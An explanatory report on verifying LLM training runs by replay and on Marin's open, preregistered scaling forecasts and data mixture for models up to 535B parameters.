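An honest rerun of a segment usually does not produce exactly the same numbers, because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and after the second 0.4 ends with 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a large run, many chips compute partial sums and then combine them in an order that depends on the type and number of chips and the software. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training by replay, lists these among the reasons two honest parties can get slightly different results. The differences then feed into every later step.

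In Google's comparison, the effect appeared even before training. With the same starting parameters, the two versions of the software agreed on the most likely next token only 98.75 percent of the time.

Exact repetition is possible if nothing in the setup changes. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) describes training software that gives bit-for-bit identical results whenever the configuration is the same, even after interruptions. When a host machine failed during midtraining, Google's engineers had to repeat 127 steps, and the logged loss for those steps matched to three decimal places. So a developer can often repeat its own run exactly, but an outsider with different chips has to settle for a close result and decide how large a difference to accept.

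### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out the problem in general terms. A developer gives a checker model weights and a training transcript, made up of the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. With high probability, the checker should accept an honest transcript and reject a false one, using a small fraction of the compute needed for training. Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests that a dishonest developer would find hard to pass all at once, but they do not claim to have proved that the tests meet this standard.

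For rerunning segments, they measure closeness relative to how far the model moved. If W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W₁ the one the developer reported and V the checker's own result, the error is

‖V − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. The checker accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold, which has to be loose enough to allow for honest rounding.

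Their new test relies on short-term memory. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out text − loss of W on d.

A high M means that the model predicts d better than it predicts comparable new text. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens and found that M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on d, then gradually declined. They found the same pattern in three Pythia models, which they could use because EleutherAI had published the order of the training data. If a developer invents checkpoints or blends two real ones, the peaks disappear or turn up in the wrong place. Testing 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

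A more patient cheat could search for a second dataset that leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues make this harder by taking away the developer's choice of starting parameters and data order. Both have to follow from a random seed s computed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can predict without computing it, and r is a number the developer picks. Changing one character in one document changes s, which changes the order of all the data. So the developer can't design a batch to push the model in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what state the model will be in when that batch comes up.

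Secretly added data remains the hardest case. The memory test cannot find it because the checker does not know what text to test for. Rerunning the right segment reveals it. In the GPT-2 experiments, this worked when 5 percent of the data in a segment was undisclosed program code, and the altered segment also showed an unusually large change between checkpoints. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or a small set of examples that plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), would go undetected, and a security-minded checker would care most about these cases.

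Olmo 3 avoids one difficulty that the paper leaves open, which is that a closed developer would have to show its data and weights to the checker. Ai2 has already published both. But in the Olmo recipe, as Google's engineers reproduced it, the seed is a fixed number that does not depend on the data, so the protection against a second dataset is missing. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, the final stage of training for Ai2's flagship Think models, where the model's own answers become training data and nobody can fix them in advance.

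Later proposals focus on preventing the developer from changing its account of the run afterwards. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger with a fingerprint of the data, the starting parameters and later checkpoints. Anyone can detect a later edit to the ledger, but the ledger does not show that the developer did the training it records. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds evidence about the computation. Software of a known version signs the record as the run proceeds. A checker then confirms that the final weights match a fingerprint in the record and reruns a sample of the updates.

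*ReplayAudit* (2026) has the developer seal its records before the random sample is drawn, so that the developer cannot prepare only the steps the checker will examine. In a test on fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sample contained ten steps. Seven passed, and the check stopped when it rejected the eighth, step 35. It never reached step 51, which a separate test showed it would also have rejected. The training in that experiment lasted about six minutes, while pretraining Olmo 3 32B took more than six weeks, so the method may not work unchanged on a run of that length.

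Governments might want such checks on each other's developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a country could give a transcript of a training run to a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of it. According to the paper, this could verify practically every property of the run, including its design and data. That seems too optimistic unless the two sides agree that small additions don't matter, because rerunning only a sample can miss them.

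### Who could afford to repeat a run

By the 6 × N × D rule, pretraining Olmo 3 7B took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and pretraining the 32B model took about 1.1 × 10^24, so the 7B run that Google repeated needed roughly a quarter of the computation. Repeating the 32B pretraining would cost about $2 million at Ai2's price per chip-hour if the new run lost as much time to crashes and restarts as Ai2's did, or about $1.6 million if it lost none. It would also require a thousand H100s for five or six weeks. Wiggers (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that costs like these put advanced model development out of reach for many academic researchers and smaller laboratories. Choi and colleagues note that a government trying to repeat every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

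Sampling costs far less. If the 1.3 percent figure held for a model of this size, the memory tests on Olmo 3 32B would cost about $25,000, and a university group could also rerun a few segments for a few thousand dollars each. The group would still need enough chips at once to hold the model.

Smaller groups can also use open records to check claims at a reduced scale. In *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on eight public datasets. They first compared their training procedure with an open reference model from Hugging Face. With FineWeb-Edu as the training data, their model averaged 0.549 across a set of benchmarks and the reference 0.541, even though theirs used 50 billion fewer tokens. That run took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/350 of the computation for Olmo 3 32B. The ranking of the datasets stayed the same across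 the model sizes tested. Experiments of this size can show whether one dataset is better than another for small models, but not whether a particular large run went as its developer reported.

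## Marin's scaling ladder: forecasting a run in public before it starts

Developers can use small training runs to forecast the results of large ones, as well as to rank datasets. If the small runs' losses fall in a regular way as computation grows, a developer can extend the trend to predict the loss of a run hundreds of times larger. Marin publishes such forecasts before its large runs start, so anyone can compare them with the outcome. It began doing so after two runs that nobody could have forecast this way, because the team kept changing the recipe during training.

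### How Marin works in public

Marin follows the example of open-source software. It first publishes a hypothesis, then settings that outsiders can review, then live measurements. According to Huxiu, Marin's founders credited BLOOM, Pythia, OLMo and others with opening up data, code and logs, but thought open models still lacked the habits of open-source development, where anyone can read a bug report, propose a fix or criticise someone else's.

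Marin lists six experiments in the run that trained its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin 32B, each with its own discussion thread. The name of an experiment's settings file usually begins with the thread's number, so a reader who notices an odd bend in a curve can find the settings behind it and the discussion that led to them. The team abandoned three of the experiments, but the threads and curves for those three are still public.

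Marin's records of smaller experiments are rougher. In one entry in its list, the team concludes that a text filter based on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange "seems to lead to better loss" than two alternatives, then calls this a loose end it should pursue. Few papers would include a result this preliminary, but another group choosing a filter might still want to know about it.

### Marin 8B, a run without a fixed plan

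In its first large run, Marin tried to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. The team didn't know the best recipe, so it started with what it had and expected to change it along the way. Marin divides the run into five phases, named after animals, and says nobody planned them in advance.

Most of the changes depended on the compute, data and time available. The team gained access to a larger cluster and increased the batch size. When it began to run out of its main dataset, it lowered the learning rate and switched to a more selective data mixture, as developers do towards the end of training. It then found that it had time to continue, so it raised the learning rate again and moved to a different dataset. The run ended with a second, longer decline in the learning rate, by which point the model had processed about 12.7 trillion tokens. Some changes corrected mistakes. For the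 first 2.7 trillion tokens, for example, the model had used Llama 2's settings for representing the order of tokens instead of Llama 3's, as the team had intended.

Marin's finished base model still scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B on average, at 66.6 against 65.3 across 19 tests. It scored higher on 14, the same on 2 and lower on 3. Describing this as "better or equal on 16 of 19" overstates the lead, because two of the benchmarks appear twice, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and the margin on one test is a tenth of a point. Marin also warns that questions from many of these tests occur in the public datasets it used, and that Llama's training data has the same problem. The comparison supports the claim that Marin met its goal of matching Llama.

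### Marin 32B and its loss spikes

For the next model, the team mostly scaled up the 8B recipe. Marin had one full-time employee at the time, and Hall recalls starting the run on borrowed chips that Google could take back at any moment. For about 70,000 steps the loss fell as expected, but it spiked more often than in the 8B run.

Percy Liang posted the loss curve, and outsiders disagreed about it. According to a public report Marin began during the run, some "told us we were already doomed". Others said privately that spikes were acceptable if the loss recovered quickly, which it did. The model was also well ahead of the 8B model at the same amount of computation, although the two were trained on different data.

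The engineers noticed that each spike followed an unusually large update to the parameters, so they tried to limit such updates. First they lowered the cap on the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, from 1.0 to 0.2. Later they shrank any update that was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. At the suggestion of Luca Soldaini of Ai2, they also made the software skip suspicious steps. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The team also accidentally switched one of the measures off for a few thousand steps.

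Near step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. The engineers tried skipping the step that seemed to cause the spike. They also tried rebuilding the optimizer's record of past updates and, in another attempt, switching to a newer optimizer called Muon, but neither kept the run stable for long.

The repair that worked was adding QK-Norm to the half-trained model. A language model's attention mechanism computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, and multiplies them to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. If the queries and keys grow too large, the weights become extreme and training can turn unstable. QK-Norm rescales both before the multiplication. When the team added it, they kept the existing parameters and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first, then recovered within about 6.5 billion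 tokens according to the report from the time, or about 10 billion according to the later retrospective, and it did not spike again.

The Marin team knew about QK-Norm before the run started, and other developers had reported that it helped. The team left it out because the 8B run and a 70B trial had both been stable without it, a decision it attributed to hubris in its retrospective. The 70B trial is the more worrying part for anyone who relies on trial runs. It was larger than the model that failed, so size alone could not have been the problem, and a trial can be stable simply because it ends too early or uses slightly different settings.

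Two more faults appeared in the last stage of the run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison because the training data contained the test questions in a different format from the one the test program used. After training on them, the model assigned the program's format such a low probability that it did worse. If the leaked questions had raised the score by a believable amount, Marin would probably have found the error later or not at all.

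The other fault was in the shuffling of the data. To avoid storing a huge list, the software computed the position of each block of text with the formula

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N,

where N is the number of blocks, x is a block's place in the training order, p(x) is its place in the file, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. "Mod N" means that the count starts again from zero when it reaches N. Each block comes up exactly once if a and N have no common factor. But if a is very small compared with N, successive values of p(x) lie close together, and the model reads long stretches of similar text. The team suspected this when the training loss shifted to a new level near step 190,000 while the loss on held-out text stayed the same.

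Marin fixed both faults and repeated the whole stage from step 160,000, discarding a run of 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as the 6.4 trillion used to train the released model. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 29.3 to 42.7. On Marin's 19 tests, the final model averaged 65.2, ahead of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B at 63.2 and behind Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B at 68.1. The retrospective lists the discarded version's scores in the same table.

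### Extending a curve

After the 32B run, Marin joined Open Athena and grew from one full-time employee to ten. Hall says the aim for the following year was to replace "improvisation and heroics" with science and infrastructure, and forecasts were central to that aim. A forecast from small models is only meaningful if the large model follows the same recipe, so the team could no longer improvise the recipe during the run.

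Forecasts of this kind use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of the small runs:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a).

- C is the total computation of a run, in FLOP.
- L(C) is the loss that a run of that size should reach.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly: many different words could follow "She opened the".
- A sets the size of the rest of the loss, the part that more computation can reduce.
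- a sets how quickly that part shrinks. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by 10^(−a).

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the basic finding as a power law, which is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. With the constant E in the formula, the line is straight only if one first subtracts E from the loss. Nobody can measure E directly, so it has to be estimated in the fit along with A and a, and small differences in E make a large difference over a long extrapolation.

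An invented example shows how much. Suppose a developer has run two small models. The one with 10^20 FLOP reached a loss of 2.40, and the one with 10^21 reached 2.20. If E is 1.5, the reducible part of the loss went from 0.90 to 0.70, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78. A run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP is 3.43 tenfold steps beyond the second model. The reducible part should therefore fall to 0.70 × 0.78^3.43, or about 0.30, which gives a loss of 1.80. The same calculation with other values of E gives other forecasts:

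| Assumed E | Exponent a | Loss at 10^20 FLOP | Loss at 10^21 FLOP | Forecast at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.109 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 1.4 | 0.097 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 0.038 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.63 |

All three curves pass exactly through both measurements. The bottom row is what the developer would get by ignoring E and drawing a straight line on the logarithmic plot, and it is much too optimistic if E is near 1.5. Two measurements are not enough to determine the formula's three unknown numbers. Three runs would give one exact solution, and the developer would need at least a fourth to check whether the formula fits.

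The example also shows why a 1 percent forecast error is significant. Most of the loss in the top row is the constant 1.5, which no training run could remove. One percent of 1.80 is 0.018, or about 6 percent of the reducible 0.30. On this curve, lowering the loss by that much takes roughly 1.7 times as much computation, so a run that finished 1 percent above its forecast would have done only as well as the curve predicts for a run with less than 60 percent of its budget. The forecasts for E = 1.5 and E = 1.4 differ by only 1.3 percent, so a result "within 1 percent" could easily be consistent with both. An error of 0.2 percent is a much stricter standard, corresponding to about 12 percent in computation.

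### Delphi and the 300-fold forecast

Marin tested the method on a suite of models called Delphi. The model card for one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes the suite as a recipe, the models trained with it and a scaling law. The compute budgets range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

For each of the smaller budgets, the team trained models of several sizes. With computation fixed, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, and loss is lowest at some intermediate size. The model on that card is far above that size, with 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest Delphi model had 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter. A developer needs some models with too few tokens to find the best size for a given budget, even though nobody would train one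 for its own sake.

The recipe must also specify how every setting changes with scale, because a learning rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one. In Delphi, the learning rate is multiplied by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference value of 2.5 billion. If nothing else changes, a run with ten times as many tokens gets about half the learning rate. The optimizer keeps the overall size of most parameter matrices fixed, so the team has one fewer setting to adjust at each scale.

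Marin kept the compute-optimal models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP out of the fit and used them as tests. It published its forecast for the largest one before the result was known, and the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast. Hall's statement that Marin can predict models "300x larger" refers to compute, not parameter count. The team also trained held-out models from more than one random starting point, so readers can see how much the loss varies by chance.

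This is the strongest of Marin's published results on forecasting. The error was small, the extrapolation was long, and the checkpoints and plot data are available, so anyone can fit a different curve. But Delphi was a favourable case because its models are dense and its recipe is designed for the lowest loss at a given training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for longer instead, because it is cheaper to run.

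### The 129B run and the ladder for 535B

The next forecast was for a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) reports that the team had launched the run about a month earlier with a preregistered loss of 2.252. Hall reports that the final loss was within 1 percent of the forecast, or between about 2.23 and 2.27, and according to the summary published alongside Liang's post, it beat the forecast. By the standard of the invented example, that result is respectable but much looser than Delphi's.

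The team also used scaling curves to compare recipes. By Hall's account, the new design was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe in theory, but only 3.6 times as efficient on the older Google chips Marin was using. The theoretical figure includes only arithmetic operations, not the extra time a mixture of experts spends moving tokens between chips.

Dial writes that both the 129B run and Snowball, the smaller mixture-of-experts model that followed it, finished within 1 percent of their targets with no loss spikes. These results influenced the design of Marin 535B-A23B. The evidence of stability would not apply to a design that differed greatly from the earlier two, so a new component had to offer a larger benefit to be included.

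The ladder for the 535B run had four models. According to Huxiu, the smallest had 1.6 billion parameters, with 61 million active, and the largest had 27.7 billion, with about 1.2 billion active. The largest was therefore about a nineteenth the size of the final model in both total and active parameters. Together, the four models used about 1 percent of the computation planned for the main run. Open Athena describes the runs behind the forecast as 300 times smaller, which must refer to computation, because a model with a nineteenth of the active parameters and about a sixteenth of the tokens needs roughly a three-hundredth of the operations.

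The ladder gave the engineers a guide to what normal training would look like. In some of the small models, the size of the gradient rose during the first 40 percent of training and then fell as the learning rate declined. The same pattern in the 535B model would not be a reason to stop the run, but a clear departure from it would. However, the gradient grew to more than four in long trials without z-loss, a stabilising term that penalises the model when the raw scores behind its predictions become too large.

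The engineers also looked for faults they had no particular reason to expect. Dial spent the month before launch running as much as possible on the new machines and reading plots by hand. The team found a calculation, split across several chips, that went wrong about once in 10,000 steps in one run out of ten. They also found that the table that turns tokens into numbers was close to failure at the planned learning rate, even though it trained normally and would have passed an ordinary trial. In a small test model, the largest gradient spike at that rate was about 6 times the median. Raising the rate by 20% increased the spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team changed how the optimizer handled the table.

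No scaling ladder could remove all the risk. Huxiu points out that communication between chips and the balance of work among the experts may cause problems at 535 billion parameters that do not occur at 27.7 billion. The 32B run had already shown that a stable trial does not guarantee a stable full run.

### What the forecast for 535B committed Marin to

The team posted its forecast of the 535B run's loss on Paloma as a comment in the run's public GitHub thread. Paloma is a benchmark made of a fixed collection of texts from many sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, Reddit and the message board 4chan. A fixed test set is better for forecasting than the training loss, which shifts whenever the data mixture changes.

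The 8B run had shown that loss on Paloma can rise for reasons that have little to do with a model's usefulness. When the team lengthened the periods in which it lowered the learning rate, the loss fell on some parts of Paloma and rose on others. The engineers traced the rise to texts that always ended with a space, unlike Marin's training data. The model had come to assign those final spaces a lower probability.

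Open Athena calls the forecast a "lower bound on performance" because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. In other words, the final loss should be no higher than the forecast. Such changes make the forecast less informative as a test of the scaling law. If the final loss is well below the forecast, the law may have been inaccurate or the improvements may have helped, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which. A loss above the forecast would be harder to reconcile with the law. In early September, about two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was lining up with the predictions.

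A forecast for the end of training also depends on finishing the planned run. Marin had prepared for hardware trouble and delays. Huxiu reports that if they came within the first quarter of the token budget, the team might train on fewer tokens and adjust the learning rate and data mixture to match. A fair comparison would then need a new forecast for the shorter run, though readers could still see when and why the plan changed.

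### What preregistration prevents

The main benefit of publishing a forecast in advance is that the developer cannot choose it after seeing the result. In the invented example, a developer who saw a final loss of 1.77 could present the curve with E = 1.4 as the obvious fit, and after a loss of 1.80 could do the same with E = 1.5. This need not be dishonest, because anyone fitting a curve has to decide which small runs to include and how to weight them, and it is easy to find good reasons for the choices that turn out to work.

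Preregistration also makes failed runs harder to hide, because an abandoned run leaves behind a forecast with no result. A developer could still rehearse in private and announce only the run it knew would succeed, but rehearsing a run that occupies 768 chips for about 80 days would be expensive.

Forecasting in public is less effective against caution, because a team that cares about its record can set an easy target or choose a conservative design. Dial is open about this trade-off. One of his aims was to show that Marin could train large mixture-of-experts models predictably, and he wanted an architecture that the team was confident would scale. That was sensible for a project with one chance to use the machines before December. But Marin's successful forecasts were for designs chosen partly because they were easy to forecast, so their accuracy may not carry over to a laboratory trying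 something new. Before the 535B run, Marin had reported only three large runs near their forecasts, one within 0.2 percent and two within 1 percent.

### What a loss forecast does not predict

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and it does not determine how well a model performs a particular task. In the 8B run, for example, the team continued training a mostly trained model on mixtures with more text from supposedly high-quality sources, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia. The loss on similar text improved, but the benchmark scores got worse. The team attributes this to these sources containing fewer multiple-choice questions and other exercises than the wider web. The scores improved only when the team also added FLAN, a collection of tasks written out with their answers.

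Researchers have therefore tried to forecast test scores in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Ai2 used small "ladder" models to predict the loss on a specific task's text, then used that loss to predict the score. Delphi does something similar for three benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. It first predicts how much probability a model assigns to the correct answers, then uses an S-shaped curve fitted to other models to convert that probability into a score.

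The forecast takes two steps because small models show almost no progress on the scores. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 5 to 20 percent while a wrong answer stays at 30. It still picks the wrong answer and gets no credit. In Delphi, scores stay close to chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even though the probabilities improve smoothly. The second step uses the S-shaped curve to predict where the score will start to rise, so a small error in the first step can become a large one.

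Researchers disagree about how often this works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that some studies find clear trends after suitably transforming the scores, while others find abilities that appear abruptly or tasks on which larger models do worse. A developer can't tell from the small models alone which of these patterns a new task will follow. The abrupt cases matter most for a safety assessment, because a forecast based on a smooth trend would give no warning of them.

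A pretraining forecast also does not cover the stage that most affects how people experience a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article on using loss to limit development, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. That later training teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Two models with the same Paloma score could therefore respond very differently to a dangerous request, depending on how their developers trained them after pretraining.

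## The data mixture of Marin 535B

Marin had to choose its training data before it could train a ladder or publish a forecast. Hall credits Will Held with most of this work. Held found most of the source data, ran the experiments that set the mixture, and built the evaluations the team used to judge the recipe. The team prepared the mixture with Datakit, software that turns a catalogue of public datasets into training text and helps the team decide how often to sample each kind. *Stage datakit design doc* (Wojdyla, 2026) proposed Datakit in March 2026 because Marin's existing code for these steps was scattered, used inconsistent formats, and often left it unclear where the data had come from.

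### From 152 datasets to one collection

Held counts 152 open datasets in the mixture. One of these is a group of 142 small datasets containing records of AI agents working on tasks. The largest dataset has nearly 100 million times as many tokens as the smallest. Most of the text comes from a few collections made by Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and the European Union's High-Performance Language Technologies project. The smaller sources include mathematics problems with solutions and a set of vector drawings.

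The big collections come mostly from the same public archives, such as Common Crawl, which has saved snapshots of the web since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes. Hall (2026) notes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that text from Common Crawl made up about 60 percent of GPT-3's training data. He thinks the largest companies have since switched to their own crawlers, but open developers still depend on Common Crawl.

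| Point in the pipeline | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 152 datasets | 18.71 billion | 25.25 trillion |
| Removed as duplicates | 2.33 billion | 2.13 trillion |
| Removed for containing benchmark text | – | 13.66 billion |
| Left for sorting | about 16.4 billion | about 23.1 trillion |

Datakit first converts every document to one format and gives it an identifier computed from its text. In the code that Wojdyla added in March, the identifier is the start of the text's hash. Identical documents get the same identifier, so the software can keep one and drop the rest. Later steps don't change the text. They write their results, such as quality scores, to separate files under the same identifiers, so the team can replace its quality scorer without preparing trillions of tokens again.

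The software then looks for duplicates across all the datasets, since two laboratories may have processed the same web page. This step removed about 8 percent of the tokens, and duplicates account for more than 99 percent of the tokens that Datakit discarded. The caption to one of Held's diagrams reads as though the step removed "most tokens", which is correct if it refers to the discarded tokens but contradicts his figures if it refers to the whole collection.

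Eight percent is surprisingly little, given Held's remark that many open datasets are largely duplicates of one another. One likely reason is that the upstream laboratories had already removed many copies. Another is that some of them rewrite text. If one laboratory turns a web page into questions and answers and another translates it, comparing the wording will not identify the page and its two new versions as duplicates, even though all three contain the same facts. The remaining 23.1 trillion tokens therefore probably still repeat a good deal of information.

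### Removing benchmark answers

Public datasets often contain the benchmark questions that developers use to test models. Dataset labels don't reliably identify them, because the part marked for training sometimes includes test questions. Datakit deletes any document that shares a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.06 percent of what remained after deduplication.

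The sequence length is a compromise. At five words, the software would delete documents that merely share a common phrase with a test, and at 30 it would miss any question shorter than that. Even at 13 words, exact matching misses translations and most paraphrases. For example, a test question might read, "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells five of them each week. How many remain after two weeks?" A web page with the sentence "Each week, five of a farmer's 17 sheep go to market" would reveal the problem without sharing 13 consecutive words. Because the software deletes whole documents, it may also discard a long mathematics textbook over one quoted exercise.

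Leaked benchmark answers would have done more damage here than in Marin's earlier models. Marin used benchmark scores to choose the data, so a leak could distort the training mixture as well as the reported results. If one kind of text contained many answers, small models trained on more of it would score higher, and the team would conclude that the text was good and give the large model more of it.

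### Two hundred buckets

Datakit next sorts the documents by topic and quality. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that documents about similar things get similar lists. Datakit then assigns each document to one of 40 topics, which nobody had to define beforehand. A separate model, trained on examples of better and worse text, puts each document in one of five quality bands. Combining topics and bands gives 200 buckets.

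Developers used to rely more on a single quality score, deleting everything below some threshold. But a quality filter also changes the balance of subjects. A filter that gives textbook prose high scores, for example, may delete most conversations about car repair, even if nobody decided that the model should know less about cars. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages by topic and format, examines this side effect and finds that mixing by topic and format also improves methods that select by quality. With separate buckets, developers have to decide explicitly how much text about car repair to include.

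Datakit also sets separate quality thresholds for prose, program code and mathematics, since a scorer designed for essays may give a page of equations a low score. Held argues that some low-quality text is useful because much of the text a model encounters in use is messy. Wojdyla's design included an example that deleted documents scoring below 0.8, whereas the later pipeline sorts documents into bands and uses experiments to determine how much of each to include.

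### How small runs set the weights

Each bucket has a weight, the share of training tokens drawn from it. The weight also determines how often the model trains on the same document. In a run of 18 trillion tokens, a weight of 1 percent is 180 billion tokens. If the bucket holds 45 billion tokens, the model trains on it four times, and if it holds 900 billion, the model trains on a fifth of it.

To choose the mixture weights, Marin trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture, and tested them on benchmarks. It then used these proxy runs to fit a regression, a formula that predicts the benchmark score from the weights. This let the team compare mixtures it had never trained on.

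An invented example with three buckets shows how this works.

| Proxy run | Top-band mathematics | Middle-band news | Bottom-band forum posts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 39 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 42 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 50% | 38 |
| D | 80% | 10% | 10% | 43 |

The simplest regression gives each bucket a fixed value per unit of weight. Runs A, B and C fit the formula

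score = 50 × m + 40 × n + 30 × f

exactly, where m, n and f are the shares of mathematics, news and forum posts. In run A, for instance, that is 10 + 20 + 9 = 39. But the formula's best mixture would be pure mathematics, with a predicted score of 50, and nobody should believe that. Run D exposes the problem. The formula predicts 47, and the model scored only 43, because extra mathematics becomes less useful once the model has plenty. A realistic regression needs a curve that allows for this, and the developers need to be wary of mixtures far from any they have tried.

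The real problem has 200 weights instead of three. A formula with one value per bucket has 200 values to estimate, so 1,000 runs are enough to average out some of the noise. But buckets may also affect each other. For example, program code might help a model use mathematics textbooks. There are 19,900 pairs of buckets, and 1,000 runs can't measure each pair separately, so the regression relies on most of these interactions being small or following a simple pattern.

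Small buckets are also hard to judge. The average bucket has a weight of half a percent, so doubling it changes only half a percent of the training text. This may affect a benchmark less than changing the random initialization does. The regression is therefore more reliable for broad changes, such as more mathematics and less low-quality web text, than for the exact weight of any one bucket.

The weights chosen before launch changed during the run. Dial's plot of the training loss marks an update to the mixture and a second phase after that.

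### Where the proxy runs may mislead

The method assumes that a mixture that is better for small models is also better for large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a small budget of 10^19 FLOP, they found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, and adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. This is encouraging for Marin because it suggests that a good mixture doesn't depend much on the details of the model used to find it.

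However, the 535B run used about 250,000 times the largest computing budget in that experiment, and Patel and Han warn that their data gains may shrink for larger models. Poor text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model may have room for nearly everything. They also point out that a developer who filters aggressively has to repeat the remaining text many times, and that dozens of repetitions produce a worse model than a larger dataset of lower average quality would. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, likewise expect the limited size of heavily filtered datasets to become a practical constraint as computing budgets grow.

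Small proxy runs are particularly poor at showing the effects of repeated data. Suppose a proxy run trains on 10 billion tokens and gives the 45-billion-token bucket from the earlier example a weight of 1 percent. It trains on 100 million tokens from that bucket without repeating any, while the large run goes through the whole bucket four times. Unless the developers shrink the buckets to match the proxy runs, the small models' results will make a small, excellent bucket look better than it will be at full scale.

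Some abilities also appear only in larger models. If every proxy run scores close to chance on a difficult test, the regression can't identify which text would help a larger model with it. Marin could partly avoid this by measuring how much probability the small models give to correct answers, as it did for Delphi, but that helps only with tasks that have reference answers.

The choice of benchmarks may matter more than the scale. The regression rates a bucket only by its effect on the chosen benchmarks. If none of them tests Hungarian or the ability to write a readable letter, the mixture with the best predicted scores will contain little text that teaches those things, unless that text also helps with something the benchmarks measure. The benchmarks from the 8B run favoured text containing multiple-choice questions over scientific papers and Wikipedia, so a regression based on them would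 have favoured exercises. The risk is greater when the same person runs the mixture experiments and builds the evaluations, as here, because a gap in the tests then leads to a gap in the data that no score will reveal.

Marin has published the data from its proxy runs, so other researchers can try a different regression or see which mixture weights change when they leave out a benchmark. Few developers give outsiders any way to question their mixture. Training new proxy models to study a quality that Marin didn't measure, such as how readily a model gives dangerous instructions, would cost much more than reanalyzing the published data, but far less than another 535B run.

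### Creators' control and exact repetition

Outsiders can start rebuilding the data from Marin's public catalogue and processing code, and a public table gives the number of tokens from each source. Marin accepts a dataset only if its creator has released it under a broadly permissive licence or explicitly allowed model training. Marin does not host the text itself, because Held wants creators to get credit and still be able to withdraw their data.

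This is a good reason, but the protection covers fewer people than it may seem to. The "creator" of a large web dataset is usually a laboratory such as NVIDIA or Hugging Face, so the people who wrote the pages have to persuade that laboratory to act. Some dataset publishers let authors opt out, as Hugging Face does for the Stack v3. A withdrawal also affects only later downloads. If Marin trained on a document before its author withdrew it, the model keeps whatever it learned, and anyone can keep using the released parameters.

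A few missing files hardly matter to somebody who wants to train a model similar to Marin 535B. Google's engineers, for example, reproduced the loss curve of Olmo 3 7B even though their data differed slightly from Ai2's. But even a few missing files complicate verifying a segment of Marin's training, because replaying the segment requires the same text in the same order, and each deleted document can shift the position of everything after it.

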